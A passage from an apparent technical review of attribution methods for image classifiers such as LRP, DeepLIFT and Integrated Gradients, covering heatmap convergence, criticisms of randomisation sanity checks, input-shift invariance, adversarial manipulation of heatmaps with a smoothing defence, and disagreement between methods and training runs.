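The backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by one matrix per layer, and under the z-plus rule none of these matrices has negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. Any starting relevance then produces the same heatmap, differing only in scale. The proof excludes cases where the neurons have completely separate inputs. Convolutional layers are closer to this case than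 fully connected ones because each neuron covers only a small region, so convergence across the whole image is slower.

Negative shares can prevent this convergence. Suppose that in each layer the first neuron sends 2 and −1 times its relevance to the two neurons below, and the second sends 3 and −2 times. One layer turns the explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, −1) and (3, −2), and the next turns them back, so they stay distinct however many layers there are. However, Sixt and colleagues found that LRP-αβ still converges with the common setting α = 2, β = 1, despite its negative shares.

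Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by starting the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of the modified backward passes reached at least 0.99. DeepLIFT and LRP-0 did not, and LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The paper's abstract lists only DeepLIFT as an exception because Sixt and colleagues don't count LRP-0 as a modified method.

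DeepLIFT avoids convergence because positive contributions become negative, and negative ones positive, when they pass through a negative weight. When the researchers removed this sign change, DeepLIFT's heatmaps converged too.

They also explained a random class instead of the correct one, without changing the trained network. The converging methods gave almost identical maps for the two classes, with an SSIM close to 1, whereas the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. This insensitivity to class matters less if low-level features are enough and the image contains no conflicting evidence, which Sixt and colleagues suggest may be true of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease.

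Composites partly solve the problem. On VGG-16, the heatmaps responded to randomisation because LRP-0 in the fully connected layers kept the classes distinct. However, randomisation mostly changed how strongly each region was highlighted and left the detail within regions the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the maps still converged across the whole image.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these heatmaps differently, as representing the input information that the network used rather than scoring the inputs. Even if this is right, it doesn't justify treating the numbers as shares of the prediction.

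### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defend LRP against the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them, including Binder, Montavon and Samek, helped to invent LRP. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants scored worse on randomisation than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but clearly better on a test that blurred parts of the image and recorded the model's output.

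One reason is that noise scores well on the test. Apart from small constants, one factor in SSIM is twice the covariance of two patches divided by the sum of their variances. Two patches with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 get 0.5 for this factor, while two unrelated patches get about 0. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore pass almost perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this in their calibration, where random Gaussian maps had an average SSIM of 0.00023. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their good results on the test may have little to do with the trained weights.

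The other objection concerns the order of randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful heatmap should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest with five different seeds. The lake and grass stayed irrelevant, while a hat and the outline of a fish remained visible. Residual networks also have connections that bypass the randomised layer. In a ResNet-34, the class logits before and after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed partly the same.

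These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. They are a much weaker defence of using z-plus in every layer, because neither Sixt and colleagues' comparison between two classes nor the matrix argument involves random weights. Song and colleagues found that a different removal test favoured smooth heatmaps, and a similar effect could explain some of LRP's advantage in the blurring experiment.

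Later versions of the test address some of the objections. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes can depend on the task. It uses images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learns to name the shape and another the digit, so their heatmaps should highlight different objects. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass this version, though that doesn't make Guided Backpropagation reliable in general.

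*Playing the Network Backward* reports similarity after randomising every convolutional and linear layer, which largely avoids the problem of trained lower layers. Citing Binder and colleagues, the paper also replaces SSIM with HOG and the rank correlation of absolute scores. But random noise would also produce low similarity on these measures, so low similarity isn't evidence that a heatmap is correct.

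### Shifting the inputs

Some changes to the input and network should leave a heatmap the same. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test by Kindermans and colleagues, who added a constant to the input image and changed the first layer's bias to cancel it. This doesn't affect the network's output, but it changes the heatmaps that some methods produce.

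For example, the unit y = max(0, x1 + 2·x2) returns 5 at (3, 1). Adding 1 to both inputs gives (4, 2), and a bias of −3 brings the output back to 5.

| Method | Original unit at (3, 1) | Shifted unit at (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 2) | (4, 4) |
| LRP-0, biases counted | (3, 2) | (4, 4) |
| LRP-0, biases left out | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| LRP with zB, bounds shifted from 0 and 5 to 1 and 6 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
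| DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, reference still (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, reference shifted to (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |

DeepLIFT's scores change because the reference stays at (0, 0), which after the shift corresponds to (−1, −1) in the original units. Shifting the reference along with the inputs restores the original scores. LRP-0 has no reference to shift, but zB has bounds that can be shifted instead. In a deeper network, the shift affects only the first layer, because the activations above it are unchanged, so using zB in that layer with shifted bounds keeps the whole heatmap the same.

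This problem can easily arise in practice. One program may store black as 0 and another as −1, and if a program subtracts the average colour, 0 represents that average instead. Anyone who reuses a reference input from another study needs to convert it to the new encoding.

### Changing the heatmap but not the prediction

Dombrowski and colleagues changed images so that the heatmap looked the way they wanted. They chose a target heatmap and used gradient descent to find an altered image x* that minimised

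‖h(x*) − target‖² + γ·‖f(x*) − f(x)‖²,

where h(x*) is the altered image's heatmap, f gives the network's outputs and γ sets how much weight to put on keeping those outputs the same. In one case, a photograph of a dog got the heatmap of a cat, with changes to the photograph that were hardly visible. In another, the heatmap spelled out that someone had manipulated it.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested an attack on six attribution methods on VGG-16, using 100 images for each method. The six included gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP with the z-plus and zB rules, but not DeepLIFT. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other networks.

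All the images for which a network gives the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can change the gradient's direction greatly. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in direction is at most the greatest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In a ReLU network the surface has sharp corners, where the curvature has no limit.

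The minimum network has such a corner where its two inputs are equal. The output is exactly 2 at both (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01), but the gradient switches from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The scores from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also jump at this corner.

The proposed remedy replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve, softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), when computing the explanation. A smaller β makes the corners rounder. With β = 1, the gradient of the minimum network is about (0.38, 0.50) at both points. Dombrowski and colleagues found that β of about 1 worked well and recovered the original heatmaps for all six methods. The method needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 for similar protection. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed heatmaps were also much less successful.

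Their theorem covers only the gradient, so the evidence on LRP is experimental. The smoothed heatmap also explains a slightly different network. At (2.01, 2), the smoothed minimum network returns about 1.44 instead of 2. A user should check how much the two outputs differ before presenting the smoothed heatmap as an explanation of the original prediction.

Heatmaps can also change when an attack targets only the classification. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, altered images to try to make a network misclassify them, then measured how many of the most relevant pixels stayed the same under LRP. The overlap was low even when the attack failed to change the class. Some of this change may be legitimate, because the predicted probability can change a lot before the class does. Averaging LRP over many networks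 drawn from a Bayesian model gave more stable maps, but the averaged map explains the group of networks and may not match the map for any one of them.

DeepLIFT has had less testing of this kind. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that its scores have the form M·(x − x′), with M constant as long as no neuron switches on or off. Small changes to the input would then produce proportionately small changes in the scores. Under the Rescale rule, however, M can still change while a neuron stays on, if that neuron is off at the reference. For the threshold unit, the multiplier rises from 1/11 at x = 11 to 1/6 at x = 12, though the score still changes smoothly, from 1 to 2.

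### Disagreement between methods and training runs

Krishna and colleagues found low correlations between attribution methods, a result that Sarpong and Commey cite, and called this the disagreement problem. Two methods that compute different quantities can disagree without either being wrong. But two KernelSHAP runs with the same background data should agree, so any difference between them is sampling error.

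Agreement can also depend on how researchers combine the scores. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) applied DeepLIFT to a network that detects brief arousals in sleep recordings. For a single arousal, they displayed only positive attributions above a threshold, for the ten most important channels. They ranked channels overall by adding up each channel's attributions across all time points and events.

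Suppose one method gives channels A and B scores of (4, 1) for the first event and (2, 3) for the second, and another method gives (2, 3) and (4, 1). Both totals are (6, 4), so the methods rank the channels the same overall but disagree on the top channel for each event. A clinician reviewing one arousal needs to know how well the methods agree on individual events.

Eight sleep professionals also scored recordings to test whether transparency helps. Using the transparent version as a final quality check improved their median event-level performance by about 30% over an unexplained version. But the transparent version showed the model's confidence scores and decision threshold as well as the DeepLIFT heatmaps, so the improvement may not have come from the heatmaps.

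Retraining the same network can also change the scores. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. One training run might learn f = x1, another f = x2 and a third their average. At (1, 1) with a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), each correct for its own network. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* also uses a linear model with redundant features to show that DeepLIFT fails one of the paper's four reliability conditions. The individual scores can't show which feature matters in the world, but they add up to 1 in every run. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the data should therefore train several networks and report how much the scores vary, or score redundant features as a group.

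| What differs between two heatmaps | What disagreement usually means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explained output, reference or value function | they answer different questions | choose the one that fits the question |
| Rule for dividing credit, such as Rescale or RevealCancel | both may be exact but treat interactions differently | remove the features separately and together |
| Number of steps or samples | numerical error | increase the number until the scores settle |
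| Encoding of the inputs | the reference or bounds no longer match | convert them and repeat the run |
| Software, with the same stated method | different defaults or an unsupported layer | compare the settings and the totals in each layer |
| Training run | the networks may rely on different features | report the variation or group linked features |
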